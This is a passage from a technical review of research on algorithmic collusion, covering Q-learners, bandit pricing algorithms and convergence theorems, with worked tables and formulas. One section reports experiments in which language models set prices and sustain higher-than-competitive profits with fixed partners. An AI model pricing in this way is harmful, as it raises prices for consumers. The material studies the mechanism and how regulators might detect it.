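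The example below shows how such a spell starts and ends. It uses g = 1.8 and Banchio and Mantegazza's learning rate of 0.05. The discount factor is 0 instead of their 0.9, so each estimate is just a weighted average of an action's past rewards. Both learners start with a slightly higher estimate for cooperation than for defection.

| Round | A's move | B's move | Payoffs | A's estimates (cooperate, defect) | B's estimates (cooperate, defect) |
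|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 3.600, 3.595 | 3.600, 3.560 |
| 1 | Defect (random experiment) | Cooperate | 3.8, 1.8 | 3.600, 3.605 | 3.510, 3.560 |
| 2 | Defect | Defect | 2, 2 | 3.600, 3.525 | 3.510, 3.482 |
| 3 | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3.6, 3.6 | 3.600, 3.525 | 3.515, 3.482 |

A experiments with defecting and earns enough to lift its estimate for defecting just above its estimate for cooperating. B earns so little from cooperating in that round that it also rates defecting higher. They both defect, earn only 2 each, and go back to cooperating. Further experiments will slowly raise the estimates for defecting until another spell of defection begins.

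Cooperation keeps its high rating because each learner has mostly tried it while the other learner was cooperating too. A learner that kept cooperating against a defector would soon rate cooperation close to 1.8, but these two switch at almost the same time, so neither spends much time cooperating while the other defects.

B's strategy does not respond to A's move. If B stopped learning while it was cooperating, A could defect every round and earn 3.8 instead of 3.6, so this is not collusion in the strict sense. B's learning does have a similar effect to a threat, because if either player defected for good, the other would soon defect too. Banchio and Mantegazza still call coupling a form of collusion, because its outcomes look the same as those of a cartel that punishes defectors but can't observe them perfectly.

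### Why the defection doesn't last

Single runs are too random to analyse directly. Banchio and Mantegazza therefore divide the size of every update by n and make updates n times as frequent. As n grows, luck averages out, and over any fixed stretch of time the estimates follow a smooth path whose speed is the expected update. While both learners rate cooperation higher, each learner's estimates obey

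$$\frac{dQ_C}{dt} = \alpha\left(1-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)\left[\left(1-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)2g + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,g + \gamma Q_C - Q_C\right]$$

$$\frac{dQ_D}{dt} = \alpha\,\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\left[\left(1-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)(2+g) + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,2 + \gamma Q_C - Q_D\right]$$

The factor in front of each bracket includes how often the learner takes that action, and the bracket compares the action's average payoff with its current estimate. A second pair of equations applies while both learners rate defection higher. With g = 1.8, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0, the estimates move as follows.

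| Both learners currently prefer | Estimate for cooperating | Estimate for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperating | Towards 3.51, quickly | Towards 3.71, slowly |
| Defecting | Towards 1.89, slowly | Towards 2.09, quickly |

Each learner takes its preferred action in 95% of rounds and the other in 5%, so its estimate for the preferred action changes 19 times as fast, given the same gap to close. If both estimates are near 3.5, the estimate for defecting rises slowly while the learners cooperate, until it is the higher of the two. Both learners then defect, and that estimate falls sharply while the estimate for cooperating barely changes. The estimate for cooperating becomes the higher one again more than a hundred times as fast as it was overtaken.

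In the smooth version, these cycles shrink to a single point where the two estimates are equal, and the learners divide their time between the two actions. Banchio and Mantegazza show that this point exists only if

$$\varepsilon < 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2-g}{g}}.$$

Frequent experiments would let the learners find out what cooperating earns against a defector. The table applies the formulas to several values of g.

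| g | Gain from defecting | Cooperation possible if exploration is below | Time both prefer cooperating, at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.9 | 9.5% | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 18% | 86% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 42% | 97% |
| 1.8 | 0.2 | 67% | 99% |

Even below the threshold, the outcome depends on the learners' initial estimates. If their estimates for cooperating start too low, they settle on mutual defection and stay there. Banchio and Mantegazza started their simulations with estimates higher than any payoff in the game, far above the levels that lead to mutual defection.

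The proof also assumes that the two learners start with identical estimates. When they don't, the equations become chaotic, although the estimates still hover around a similar point. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) points out that smooth averages don't exactly match the algorithm people run, and then analyses the random version.

### From the pool to markets

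Banchio and Mantegazza find the same mechanism in a market with two possible prices, 0.5 and 2. Production costs nothing, the number of units customers buy is 3 minus the lowest price, and firms that charge the same price split the sales. Each firm earns 1 if both charge 2, and 0.625 if both charge 0.5. If only one firm charges 0.5, it earns 1.25 and its rival earns nothing.

A single firm always does better by undercutting, but both firms learn the value of the high price of 2 mostly while they charge it together. Their estimates of that value therefore stay near 1 through a short price war, and they return to the high price. This coupling disappears if the firms use counterfactual updates, which also revise the estimates for prices they didn't charge, because each firm would then learn that charging 2 against a rival at 0.5 earns nothing.

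Coupling can also lead learners to divide up a market. In another simulation, two advertisers chose which of three search keywords to bid on: the first advertiser's brand name, the second's, and a neutral term. Bidding on all three was each advertiser's best choice whatever the other did. In 18 of 50 runs, however, each learned not to bid on the other's brand name, which raised its expected payoff from 0.3 to 0.6 per round. In more than half the runs, both ended up bidding on all three.

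### Price experiments that move together

Q-learners that explore at random become linked through their estimates. Other algorithms can also end up experimenting at the same time as each other. In *Algorithmic Collusion: Supra-Competitive Prices via Independent Algorithms*, Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021) studied bandit algorithms, which repeatedly choose among fixed options and learn only from the reward each choice brings. Each firm ignored its rival's price and treated that price's effect on profit as random noise.

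The firms used versions of the upper confidence bound algorithm, or UCB. The basic version gives each price the score

$$\text{average profit so far} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n}},$$

where t is the current period and n is how often the firm has tried the price, and then picks the price with the highest score. A price that the firm has rarely tried gets a large bonus, so the algorithm keeps returning to it now and then without any random exploration.

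Hansen and colleagues prove that with two prices and no noise in demand, the share of periods in which the firms charge the low price falls to zero. Each firm has to try both prices once in the first two periods. The firms either match in both periods or mismatch in both, and either way they finish with identical records. Because they apply the same rule to these records, they always charge the same price from the third period on. They then see only what matching prices earn, which leads them to the high price.

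With the pool game's payoffs at g = 1.8, two such algorithms that matched at the start would both try defection only about 11 times in the first million rounds. Each time, both would earn 2 instead of the 3.6 they get when both cooperate.

Noise in the market makes learners less likely to settle on similar, high prices. In Hansen and colleagues' simulations, two firms chose among 91 prices for two million periods. The static Nash price was 0.40 and the monopoly price was 0.80. In the noisiest market, the median price was 0.47, and the two firms' prices were within a cent of each other in 3% of simulations. In the least noisy market, the median was 0.75, and prices were that close in 69% of simulations.

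Hansen, Misra and Pai (2020) explain in an online appendix why correlated prices mislead a firm. In the simulated market, a firm sells 0.48 − 0.9p + 0.6p′ units when it charges p and its rival charges p′. If the rival always happens to charge the same price, the firm sees sales of 0.48 − 0.3p. Customers then seem only a third as sensitive to its price as they are, and the most profitable price appears to be 0.80. If the rival stays at 0.40 instead, the firm sees sales of 0.72 − 0.9p and finds the competitive price.

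Epsilon-greedy firms in this market priced at 0.41 or 0.42 at every noise level, which seems to conflict with the pool game. But these firms chose among 91 prices instead of two actions, and they weighted all past profits equally, whereas a Q-learner with a fixed learning rate gives old profits less and less weight. Hansen and colleagues didn't vary these features separately. Coupling may be harder to sustain with more than two actions, since Calvano and colleagues' memoryless firms, which had 15 prices to choose from, set near-competitive prices.

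Hansen and colleagues also looked at price records for 830 best-selling products on Amazon. Where demand seemed steadiest, judging by how regularly reviews arrived, the two leading sellers' prices tended to be more correlated and higher relative to other sellers' prices. That fits the theory, but the records don't show which algorithms the sellers used, if any, or what their costs were.

### When the learners stop experimenting

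Banchio and Mantegazza keep the exploration rate fixed. Dolgopolov (2024), in *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma*, studies how memoryless learners, including Q-learners, behave after enough exploration, in the limit as the exploration rate approaches zero. An exact relation between the learning rate and the game's payoffs determines whether they learn to cooperate or defect. The results extend to pairs of learners that explore in different ways.

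In the pool game, as with Waltman and Kaymak's firms, the learning rate determines whether a single joint experiment is enough to start cooperation. With g = 1.8 again and no weight on the future, two learners stuck in mutual defection estimate the value of defecting at 2 and of cooperating at 1.8. When both try cooperating in the same round, each receives 3.6, and a learning rate above 1/9 is enough to lift the estimate for cooperating above 2. A slower learner would need several such rounds close together, because rounds in which it cooperates alone pull the estimate back down.

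This is only one of the ways in which the learners could move between defection and cooperation, so 1/9 isn't the general condition.

### Does it matter who meets whom?

Coupling requires the same learners to keep meeting. Most pricing experiments pair the same two agents throughout training, so they can't show whether keeping the same partner matters. Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026), in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, tested this in Calvano and colleagues' market, with 33 possible prices. They registered their main hypotheses, their analysis and a frozen copy of their code on 8 September 2026, before the first main run.

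Each run had four agents. With fixed partners, the same pairs traded with each other for all 8,000 rounds. With shuffled partners, the agents changed pairs at random at the end of each episode, which lasted 50 rounds on average. Arslan and colleagues also varied whether agents could see their rival's past prices and whether they could send messages. They ran all eight combinations of these three settings five times each, which gave 20 comparisons between fixed and shuffled partners.

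Each agent combined a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with a table of Q-values. The table's top-scoring price led by at least 16.5 points, and the language model could shift the balance between two prices by at most 11, so the table always determined the measured price. An earlier version without the table, trained by policy gradient, never learned to collude. In a check, the model wrote the same sentence whatever was happening in the market, so the messages were useless. The main experiment is therefore evidence about Q-learning.

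| Fixed minus shuffled partners | Difference | 95% interval | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit gain, average over training | 0.27 | 0.20 to 0.35 | Registered |
| Retaliation beyond an ordinary best reply | 1.48 | −1.50 to 4.75 | Registered, inconclusive |
| Profit gain with rival hidden, average over training | 0.295 | 0.24 to 0.35 | Post hoc |
| Profit gain with rival hidden, end of training | 0.52 | 0.42 to 0.62 | Post hoc |
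| Profit gain with rival visible, end of training | 0.15 | −0.13 to 0.46 | Post hoc |

Fixed partners earned more than shuffled ones in all 20 comparisons. The breakdown by whether agents could see their rival's price is weaker evidence, because Arslan and colleagues chose it after registering their plan, but it bears most directly on threats. An agent whose table doesn't record the rival's price can't respond to a price cut. Among such agents, fixed partners' average profit gain still rose from 0.39 to 0.53, while shuffled partners' fell from 0.39 to 0.23.

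Most of these high prices were not equilibria. At 80% of the tested starting points for fixed pairs with hidden prices, a firm could have cut its price by four steps and profited immediately, without any response from its rival. A regulator would miss the high prices by looking only for retaliation, but would flag most of them by looking for profitable deviations.

When agents could see their rival, having a fixed partner mostly sped up learning. In exploratory runs of a million rounds without the language model, shuffled agents that could see their rivals nearly caught up with fixed pairs, trailing by only 0.08. When rivals were hidden, shuffled agents still trailed by 0.59 and earned close to the static Nash profit. But hiding the rival also gave each agent a smaller table to learn, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of visibility.

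The retaliation measure corrects a weakness of the forced-deviation test. A firm whose rival cuts its price will often earn more by cutting its own, even if it isn't trying to deter anything. Arslan and colleagues therefore subtracted the price cut that a firm would make if it played only its best reply for that round. Where the rival could see the cut, this accounted for between a third and a half of the apparent punishment, so an uncorrected test can greatly overstate punishment. The experiment had only about an even chance of detecting the smallest effect on retaliation that the researchers cared about. The agents' tables also grouped nearby prices together, and 43% of the forced cuts were too small to show up in the rival's table.

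In another test that Arslan and colleagues had registered, they froze agents that had trained with a fixed partner and paired each with one of the run's other two agents. The profit gain fell by 0.18. Like the rematching experiments by Eschenbaum and colleagues, this test doesn't show how the original pair kept its prices up. Table-only agents that had trained with shuffled partners also lost profit against complete strangers.

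### Language models that set the price themselves

In an exploratory extension, Arslan and colleagues let untrained language models choose the price directly. The prompt told each model to maximize long-run profit and listed its last 30 rounds. Shuffled agents changed partners every round. The table shows the average profit gain over the last 100 of 500 rounds when the prompt left out the rival's price.

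| Model | Fixed partner | Shuffled partners |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| Same model, new runs | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 0.73 | 0.19 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The Qwen models priced much lower when their partners kept changing, while the Mistral and OLMo models priced high whether or not their partners changed. Choosing prices at random would already give a profit gain of 0.38, so most of the difference for the smaller Qwen model came from low prices among agents whose partners kept changing.

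Part of the gap between fixed and shuffled partners arose because the shuffled agents' history mixed rounds with several rivals. When the prompt showed only rounds with the current partner, the smaller Qwen model's profit gain with shuffled partners rose from 0.04 to 0.25. When the prompt also included the rival's price, keeping partners fixed raised that model's profit gain by 0.22 in the first ten pairs of runs and by 0.01 in the next ten.

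These results don't rule out threats the way the table-based experiment does. Demand had no random element, so a model could in principle work out its rival's price from its own sales. The models also received no training during the experiment and kept no value estimates that could become coupled, although they might have adapted to the history in their prompts.

### How well does coupling explain the effect?

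Arslan and colleagues settled on coupling as a possible explanation after seeing four of the five sets of runs. They then wrote down predictions before each new test. A plain Q-learner without the language model showed the same effect in all 25 new sets of runs, with an average rise of 0.31.

Shuffling had no clear effect with only two agents, who meet each other again regardless. This rules out the timing of episodes as the cause. Fixed partners also gave no advantage to learners with counterfactual updates, as coupling predicts, but those learners' profits stayed further above the Nash level than expected. Constant exploration shrank the advantage of fixed partners from 0.36 to 0.26, a change in the predicted direction but within the margin of error.

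The learners' tables gave more direct evidence. In the main experiment with hidden rivals and no messages, partners' tables became more similar to each other than to non-partners' tables, and this didn't happen with shuffled partners. But in the 25 new sets of plain Q-learners with hidden rivals, the tables of agents that had never met were also slightly correlated (0.017, compared with 0.036 for partners), so about half of the partners' similarity didn't come from playing together.

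Another explanation fits most of the same tests. An agent that meets several partners may learn the best reply to their average behaviour, which is more competitive than a single steady partner's. In a variant that Arslan and colleagues ran by mistake, each agent kept about three permanent partners and earned profits close to those of fully shuffled agents, which both explanations can account for. Of the 15 predictions, seven held in direction, one held in part, four failed, and three could not be scored. Arslan and colleagues conclude that their results are consistent with coupling but don't establish it.

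## When can cooperation between Q-learners be proved?

Coupling can make learners without memory cooperate, but either could then profit by defecting if the other stopped learning. It is harder to prove that Q-learners will reach strategies from which neither gains by deviating, because each learner keeps changing the other's environment. *Can Decentralized Q-learning learn to collude?* (2024) noted that no algorithm known to collude had a convergence guarantee. Three sets of theorems cover parts of the problem.

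### Pavlov and its rivals

The memory-one prisoner's dilemma is the simplest game in which learners can punish each other. Each player remembers only the last round, so it can face four situations. The table lists a player's own last move first, and C stands for cooperating.

| Strategy | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | D | D | D | D |
| Lose-shift | D | D | D | C |
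| Grim trigger | C | D | D | D |
| Pavlov | C | D | D | C |

Pavlov is another name for win-stay lose-shift. In the pool game with g = 1.8, a Pavlov player repeats its move after defecting against a cooperator (which earns 3.8) or mutual cooperation (3.6), and switches after mutual defection (2) or cooperating against a defector (1.8). Two lose-shift players alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, earning an average of 2.8 each per round.

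Suppose two cooperating players use the same strategy and player A defects once by mistake. Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, is included for comparison.

| Round | Pavlov (A, B) | Tit-for-tat (A, B) | Grim trigger (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (A slips) | D, C | D, C | D, C |
| 2 | D, D | C, D | D, D |
| 3 | C, C | D, C | D, D |
| 4 | C, C | C, D | D, D |

With Pavlov, A earns 3.8 and then 2, instead of 3.6 twice. It gains 0.2 at once and loses 1.6 a round later, so a deliberate defection doesn't pay if the discount factor is at least 0.2/1.6 = 0.125. In general, Pavlov is an equilibrium when

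$$\gamma \ge \frac{T-R}{R-P}.$$

The players also have no reason to skip the punishment. After one of them defects alone, each expects the other to defect in the next round, so cooperating would earn 1.8 instead of 2 and delay the return to cooperation by a round.

Pavlov punishes for only one round, so it deters defection only when the temptation is weaker than grim trigger requires. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 from the first section, the threshold for the discount factor is 2/2 = 1, so Pavlov deters no player who discounts the future at all. Grim trigger works with those payoffs if the discount factor is at least one half. In the pool game, Pavlov can be an equilibrium only if g is above 4/3. Always defecting is an equilibrium in all these games, so a proof has to show which equilibrium the learners reach.

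### From defection to cooperation

In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues prove that Q-learners can move from always defecting to Pavlov. The learners start out defecting in all four situations, just after a round of mutual defection. In the first theorem they never explore. Pavlov must be an equilibrium, and the starting estimates must fall within certain ranges. For g = 1.8 and a discount factor of 0.6, the values in the paper's main experiments, the ranges are:

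- After mutual defection, the estimate for cooperating is between 5 and 6.5.
- After mutual cooperation, the estimate for cooperating is between 6.5 and 9, and higher than the estimate for defecting after mutual defection.

Permanent mutual defection is worth 2/(1 − 0.6) = 5 and permanent cooperation is worth 9. Alternating between the two, starting with defection, is worth 6.5. The example below starts within these ranges and uses a learning rate of 0.1.

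| Round | Both players | Estimates after DD (cooperate, defect) | Estimates after CC (cooperate, defect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 6.00, 7.00 | 8.00, 8.50 |
| 1–17 | Defect | 6.00, 5.999 | 8.00, 8.50 |
| 18 | Cooperate | 6.27, 5.999 | 8.00, 8.50 |
| 19 | Defect | 6.27, 5.999 | 8.00, 8.23 |
| 20 | Cooperate | 6.50, 5.999 | 8.00, 8.23 |
| 21 | Defect | 6.50, 5.999 | 8.00, 7.99 |
| 22 | Cooperate | 6.69, 5.999 | 8.00, 7.99 |
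| 23 | Cooperate | 6.69, 5.999 | 8.04, 7.99 |

Defecting keeps earning less than the players estimated, so they lower their estimate for it until it falls below their estimate for cooperating. They are then playing lose-shift, and they alternate between cooperating and defecting for four rounds. During those rounds their estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation also falls, and from round 22 onward they always cooperate.

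If the estimate for cooperating after mutual defection had started below 5, the players would never have tried it. They could have kept alternating forever if the estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation had started below 6.5. The limit of 9 ensures that, once the players have settled on cooperation, it does not return less than they estimated.

The players learn to cooperate here, but they don't learn to punish. Neither ever defects alone, so the estimates for CD and DC never change. Pavlov's defection in those two situations is left over from the starting table, which prescribed defection everywhere.

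### Exploration and neural networks

A second theorem adds random exploration. For any probability below 1, the players reach "Pavlov or lose-shift" with at least that probability if the learning and exploration rates are small enough. The number of rounds needed grows in proportion to one over the learning rate. The proof bounds how many random moves are likely before each switch and how far each random move can shift an estimate.

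This guarantee is limited. Two lose-shift players defect half the time, and their strategies are not an equilibrium, because a player who defects in the cooperative round gains 0.2 and loses nothing later. The theorem also proves only that the players reach one of the two strategies, not that they stay with it forever.

Bertrand and colleagues simulated each combination of learning and exploration rates 100 times, for 2,000 rounds each. Low rates made cooperation more likely, and at an exploration rate of 20% the players never cooperated. They say this is because Pavlov is no longer stable at that rate. But by their own formula, Pavlov remains consistent with its own estimates up to an exploration rate of about 26% at these payoffs, so random moves may instead have kept the players from reaching Pavlov or sticking to it.

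To get suitable starting values, they suggest first training against a partner that moves at random. With the payoffs above, this gives estimates of 7.05 for cooperating and 7.25 for defecting in every situation. The estimate for cooperating exceeds the limit of 6.5, so the theorem doesn't apply. But with no exploration and a learning rate of 0.1, learners that start from these values still reach Pavlov after nine rounds, so the theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

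Bertrand and colleagues also used this warm-up for a small neural network, which then played itself while its exploration rate fell from 50% to 1%. It reached Pavlov after about 6,000 training steps, but by a different route from the theorem's. When its partner alone had defected in the previous round, the network first learned to respond by cooperating and only later by defecting. The five runs suggest that the result extends beyond tabular Q-learning, but they don't confirm the theorem's account of how learners reach Pavlov.

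### One learner or two?

"Self-play" here means that both players choose their moves from the same Q-table, which the algorithm updates from the first player's experience. The players are therefore not independent learners. Without exploration, their moves always match, so the updates never include the payoff for cooperating against a defector.

Two separately stored tables with identical starting values would follow the same path if neither player explored. If their starting values differ, one player may begin to cooperate while the other is still defecting, and earn 1.8 instead of 3.6. Random exploration can cause the same mismatch. The theorems don't cover either case, and Bertrand and colleagues call self-play the major limitation of their analysis.

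Simulations suggest that separate learners can still cooperate. *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (Barfuss and Meylahn, 2023) reports cooperation rates of up to 80% between two agents with one round of memory. High rates required patient agents that explored little and learned slowly, and random fluctuations in learning doubled the final rate. But the settings that made cooperation likely also made it slow to develop. Bertrand and colleagues interpret these results as showing two players that switch between strategies but mostly play Pavlov. In den Boer and colleagues' two-price market, 41% of separately trained pairs ended with both firms playing Pavlov.

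### Locking in a price with separate tables

In *Learning to Charge More*, Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026) give every firm its own table and allow any number of firms and any finite list of prices. Each firm observes the previous period's prices. It explores for a limited time using softmax, the same method as the Boltzmann exploration used by Waltman and Kaymak's firms, and then always charges its top-rated price.

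Their first theorem gives two conditions under which all firms charge the same high price forever once exploration ends. First, each firm must rate that price highest, both after the prices it has just seen and after a period in which every firm charged the high price. Second, after such a period, each firm's estimate of the value of charging any other price must be no more than the value of charging the high price forever. In the two-price version of Calvano and colleagues' market, that value is about 6.75 for the monopoly price.

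From then on, each firm's estimate for the high price moves towards the value of charging it forever. The estimates for other prices never change, because no firm tries them. The conditions concern only what the firms have learned, so the price can stay high even if a firm would profit from undercutting.

A second theorem shows that firms can meet these conditions when every estimate starts at zero. Suppose that all n firms happen to choose the high price in every one of L exploration periods. Their estimates for it rise above zero, while their estimates for undercutting stay at zero. The probability of this single path gives a lower bound on the probability of lock-in:

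$$\Pr(\text{lock-in}) \ge \prod_{t=1}^{L}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{1+m\,e^{-y_t^i/\beta_t}}.$$

Each firm has m + 1 prices to choose from, β is the exploration temperature, and y is the lowest possible value of firm i's estimate for the high price by period t on this path. In the two-price market with ten exploration periods, a learning rate of 0.15 and a temperature of 0.1, the bound is about 0.5%. The same formula gives about 0.1% for the static Nash price, which can lock in for the same reason. These bounds don't account for the other 99.4% of the probability, most of which belongs to paths on which firms try both prices.

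The bound shrinks quickly in larger markets. In each of the first two periods, a firm on this path has no experience of its current situation, so it picks among its prices with equal probability. The bound is therefore at most (m + 1)^(−2n). With 15 prices, this is 1 in 50,625 for two firms and 1 in 11.4 million for three. The bound proves that lock-in is possible, but it doesn't estimate how often lock-in happens and can't explain why nearly all of Calvano and colleagues' sessions ended with high profits.

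Another result covers Q-tables with randomly drawn starting values. If those values favour the high price strongly enough, exploration can't undo the ranking. But the proof requires the learning rates over the whole exploration phase to add up to less than 0.25. At Calvano and colleagues' rate of 0.15, the sum reaches 0.30 after two periods of exploration.

Chica and colleagues classify the lock-in from a zero table as spurious collusion. If a firm undercut the others, they would usually have no learned estimates for the new situation and would choose prices at random rather than punish it. Other tables would produce real punishment. For example, firms play grim trigger if they rate the high price best after a round in which everyone charged it and the competitive price best after any other round. Chica and colleagues show when this is an equilibrium, but not how likely firms are to learn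 it.

The first theorem also holds for epsilon-greedy exploration that fades quickly enough, as in Calvano and colleagues' experiments, instead of stopping on a fixed date. After long exploration, however, firms have tried undercutting many times, so a low estimate of its value may reflect the retaliation that followed rather than a lack of experience.

### Learners that adjust quantities smoothly

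Q-tables can't handle actions that vary continuously. *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion* (Possnig, 2024) studies actor-critic Q-learners. Each has a critic that estimates the value of every action, and an actor that moves the policy a little towards the action with the highest estimate and adds a small random change. The steps must shrink towards zero, but slowly enough for learning to continue. The critic must also become increasingly accurate about the best response to the rivals' current policies.

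Over time, such learners behave like players who continually move towards their best responses. An equilibrium is stable if small disturbances die out under this process. Possnig proves that the learners settle on any given stable equilibrium with positive probability, and never on an unstable one. The learners may also end up in a cycle, so the theorems don't guarantee that they reach an equilibrium.

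Whether firms learn to compete can depend on what they remember. In Possnig's main example, two firms choose quantities, see a noisy market price and share a record that can take two values. If the record shows only whether the last price was above or below a cutoff, the firms can learn the static Nash quantities. Under a different rule, a high price leaves the record unchanged and a low price flips it. This rule resembles the Pavlov strategy, in which a player repeats an action after a good result and switches after a bad one.

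Static Nash is unstable if |b + d| > 1. The term b is how much a firm's best output changes when its rival produces one more unit, counting only today's profit. The term d is the additional change that occurs because output affects the future record. In a textbook market with straight-line demand and constant unit costs, b is −1/2. With the simple price record, d is zero, so static Nash is stable. With the flipping record, d is positive, and static Nash becomes unstable once d exceeds 1.5.

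Under some demand and cost conditions, if firms are patient enough, the flipping record makes static Nash impossible to learn. It also creates a collusive equilibrium in which firms produce less than the Nash quantity under A and more under B. Firms can learn this equilibrium if it meets a further stability condition. Unlike the lock-in from a zero table, this equilibrium includes a threat that makes deviation unprofitable.

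### Would a deployed system meet the assumptions?

| | Bertrand and colleagues | Chica and colleagues, zero table | Possnig |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners | One shared table | One table per firm | One actor and critic per firm |
| Setting | Two players, two moves | Any number of firms, any finite price list | Continuous actions, a finite shared record |
| Exploration | None, or rare | Softmax for a limited time | Random nudges throughout |
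| Learning rate | Small and constant | Constant, or falling slowly enough | Falls towards zero |
| Starting point | Estimates in set ranges | All estimates zero | No set starting values |
| Guarantee | Pavlov without exploration; Pavlov or lose-shift with high probability otherwise | High price forever with positive probability | Stable equilibria with positive probability, unstable ones never |

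Chica and colleagues' assumptions come closest to what competing sellers might use. Each seller could keep its own table, start it at zero, watch public prices and stop experimenting after a trial period. But all the sellers would have to stop experimenting by a common date, and the profit from each combination of prices would have to stay the same over time. A change in demand or costs would alter those profits.

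Sellers would meet the self-play assumption only in unusual cases, such as when one supplier trains a single model against itself and sells it to competitors. Possnig's theorems allow for noisy prices and separate learners, but software that keeps a constant learning rate to follow a changing market violates the step-size condition. It would also be hard to check that the critic keeps up with the rivals' policies. A seller in a changing market would therefore not meet any of the three sets of assumptions, so any argument for expecting collusion there has to be based on experiments.

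## Which features of the learning algorithm raise or remove collusion?

In experiments that change one part of the learning algorithm and keep the market the same, one of the largest effects on collusion comes from which estimates a firm revises after each period. An own-action update revises only the estimate for the price the firm charged, while a counterfactual update revises the estimate for every price, using what each would have earned against the price the rival charged.

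### Learning only from the price charged

*The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) compares the two kinds of update. Two firms sell an identical product that costs 2 to make. Customers buy one unit in total from the cheaper firm at any price up to 10, so the monopoly price is 10. Firms with equal prices split the sale. Each firm chooses among 100 prices, and the static Nash prices are 2.03 and 2.13. The firms have no memory and put no weight on future profits, so a threat could not influence them.

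Each firm always charges the price with the highest estimated profit. The estimates start at random values between 10 and 20, above the highest possible profit of 8, and each update moves an estimate a tenth of the way towards the profit earned.

With counterfactual updates, prices settled at 2.13 in all 100 runs within about 105 periods. With own-action updates, prices took up to 4,600 periods to settle. The median settled price was 8.34, and no run settled below 5.06.

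An example with rounded prices shows how a firm can keep overlooking a profitable price cut. Both firms charge 8 and earn 3 each. If one firm cut its price to 7, it would take the whole market and earn 5. But earlier in training, that firm tried a price of 7 fifteen times while its rival was charging less, and it sold nothing each time. Those failures lowered its estimate for 7 from 12 to 2.47, below its estimate of 2.80 for 8. The table shows its next three updates if the rival stays at 8.

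| Period | Own-action: estimate for 8 | Own-action: estimate for 7 | Counterfactual: estimate for 8 | Counterfactual: estimate for 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.80 | 2.47 | 2.80 | 2.47 |
| 1 | 2.82 | 2.47 | 2.82 | 2.72 |
| 2 | 2.84 | 2.47 | 2.84 | 2.95 |
| 3 | 2.85 | 2.47 | 2.85 | 3.16 |

With counterfactual updates, the firm rates a price of 7 above 8 after two periods and undercuts its rival in the third. With own-action updates, its estimate for 8 climbs towards 3 while its estimate for 7 stays at 2.47, so it never tries 7 again. The estimate for 7 was reasonable when the rival was cheaper, but the firm could now correct it only by charging 7.

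Asker and colleagues prove that if learners use counterfactual updates and ignore the future, any prices they settle on form a static Nash equilibrium. Learners with own-action updates can settle on any price on the list if their starting values are spread widely enough.

High prices were rarer with more firms. With own-action updates, three firms settled above the Nash level in 71.5% of 1,000 runs. Five firms did so in only 12%, and their median price was competitive. This is probably because each firm gets a smaller share of the profit at a high price, so its estimate for some other price is more likely to exceed that share. But the number of firms mattered much less in a market with logit demand, where 67% of the five-firm runs still ended above Nash.

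### Knowing only that demand slopes down

A firm can calculate exactly how much profit it would have made at prices it did not set only if it knows its rival's price and how customers respond to prices. A losing bidder can make a similar calculation if the auctioneer reveals the minimum bid that would have won. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, argue that sellers on large online platforms often lack the information needed for this calculation and see only the profit from the price they set.

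Asker and colleagues tested an intermediate case, in which a firm sees only its own sales but assumes that it would not sell more at a higher price or less at a lower one. If it sells nothing at 7, it concludes that it would have sold nothing at 8 either, and lowers its estimate for 8. If it sells half a unit at 8, it concludes that it would have sold at least half a unit at 7, for a profit of at least 2.5.

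This assumption alone lowered the price in every run to between 2.03 and 3.84, and prices settled at least ten times as fast. It works mostly by lowering the estimates for high prices early in training. In the example above, the firm would raise its estimate for a price of 7 only from 2.47 to 2.473, because the assumption guarantees a profit of 2.5, not the actual 5. With logit demand, the assumption lowered prices by less.

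### When counterfactual learners are patient

Counterfactual updates no longer guarantee competitive prices once firms value future profits. Asker and colleagues gave each firm a discount factor of 0.95, a memory of both firms' last prices and a list of 25 prices to choose from. The table shows the median price across 100 runs. The highest static Nash price was 2.51.

| Update | Two firms | Two firms with random experiments | Three firms |
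|---|---|---|---|
| Own-action | 10.00 | 9.58 | 9.17 |
| Own-action, assuming demand slopes down | 7.50 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Counterfactual | 6.25 | 4.59 | 3.34 |

A counterfactual learner learns what a price cut would earn today without making one, but it still has to estimate what would follow. Suppose again that both firms charge 8 and earn 3 per period, which is worth 60 if it continues forever at a discount factor of 0.95. Cutting to 7 earns the firm 5 today and puts it in a situation where it has just undercut its rival. If the firm estimates the value of that situation as V, it stays at 8 as long as 5 + 0.95V is below 60, or V is below about 57.9. While it stays at 8, it never reaches that situation, so it can't correct V. A low V may reflect retaliation that would really happen, or just a few bad experiences early in training.

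Most of the price increase in this market did not require threats. Own-action learners with neither memory nor patience had a median price of 8.34. Adding memory alone raised it to 8.75, and adding both raised it to 10. In the 2020 experiments by Calvano and colleagues, by contrast, memoryless firms priced almost competitively even though they also used own-action updates.

### Starting values and exploration

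Calvano and colleagues attribute the difference to optimistic starting values, which led memoryless firms to high prices in their 2023 experiments. When they combined these starting values with random exploration, more exploration brought prices closer to cost. With random exploration alone and 100 prices to choose from, memoryless firms ended up at a price almost indistinguishable from cost.

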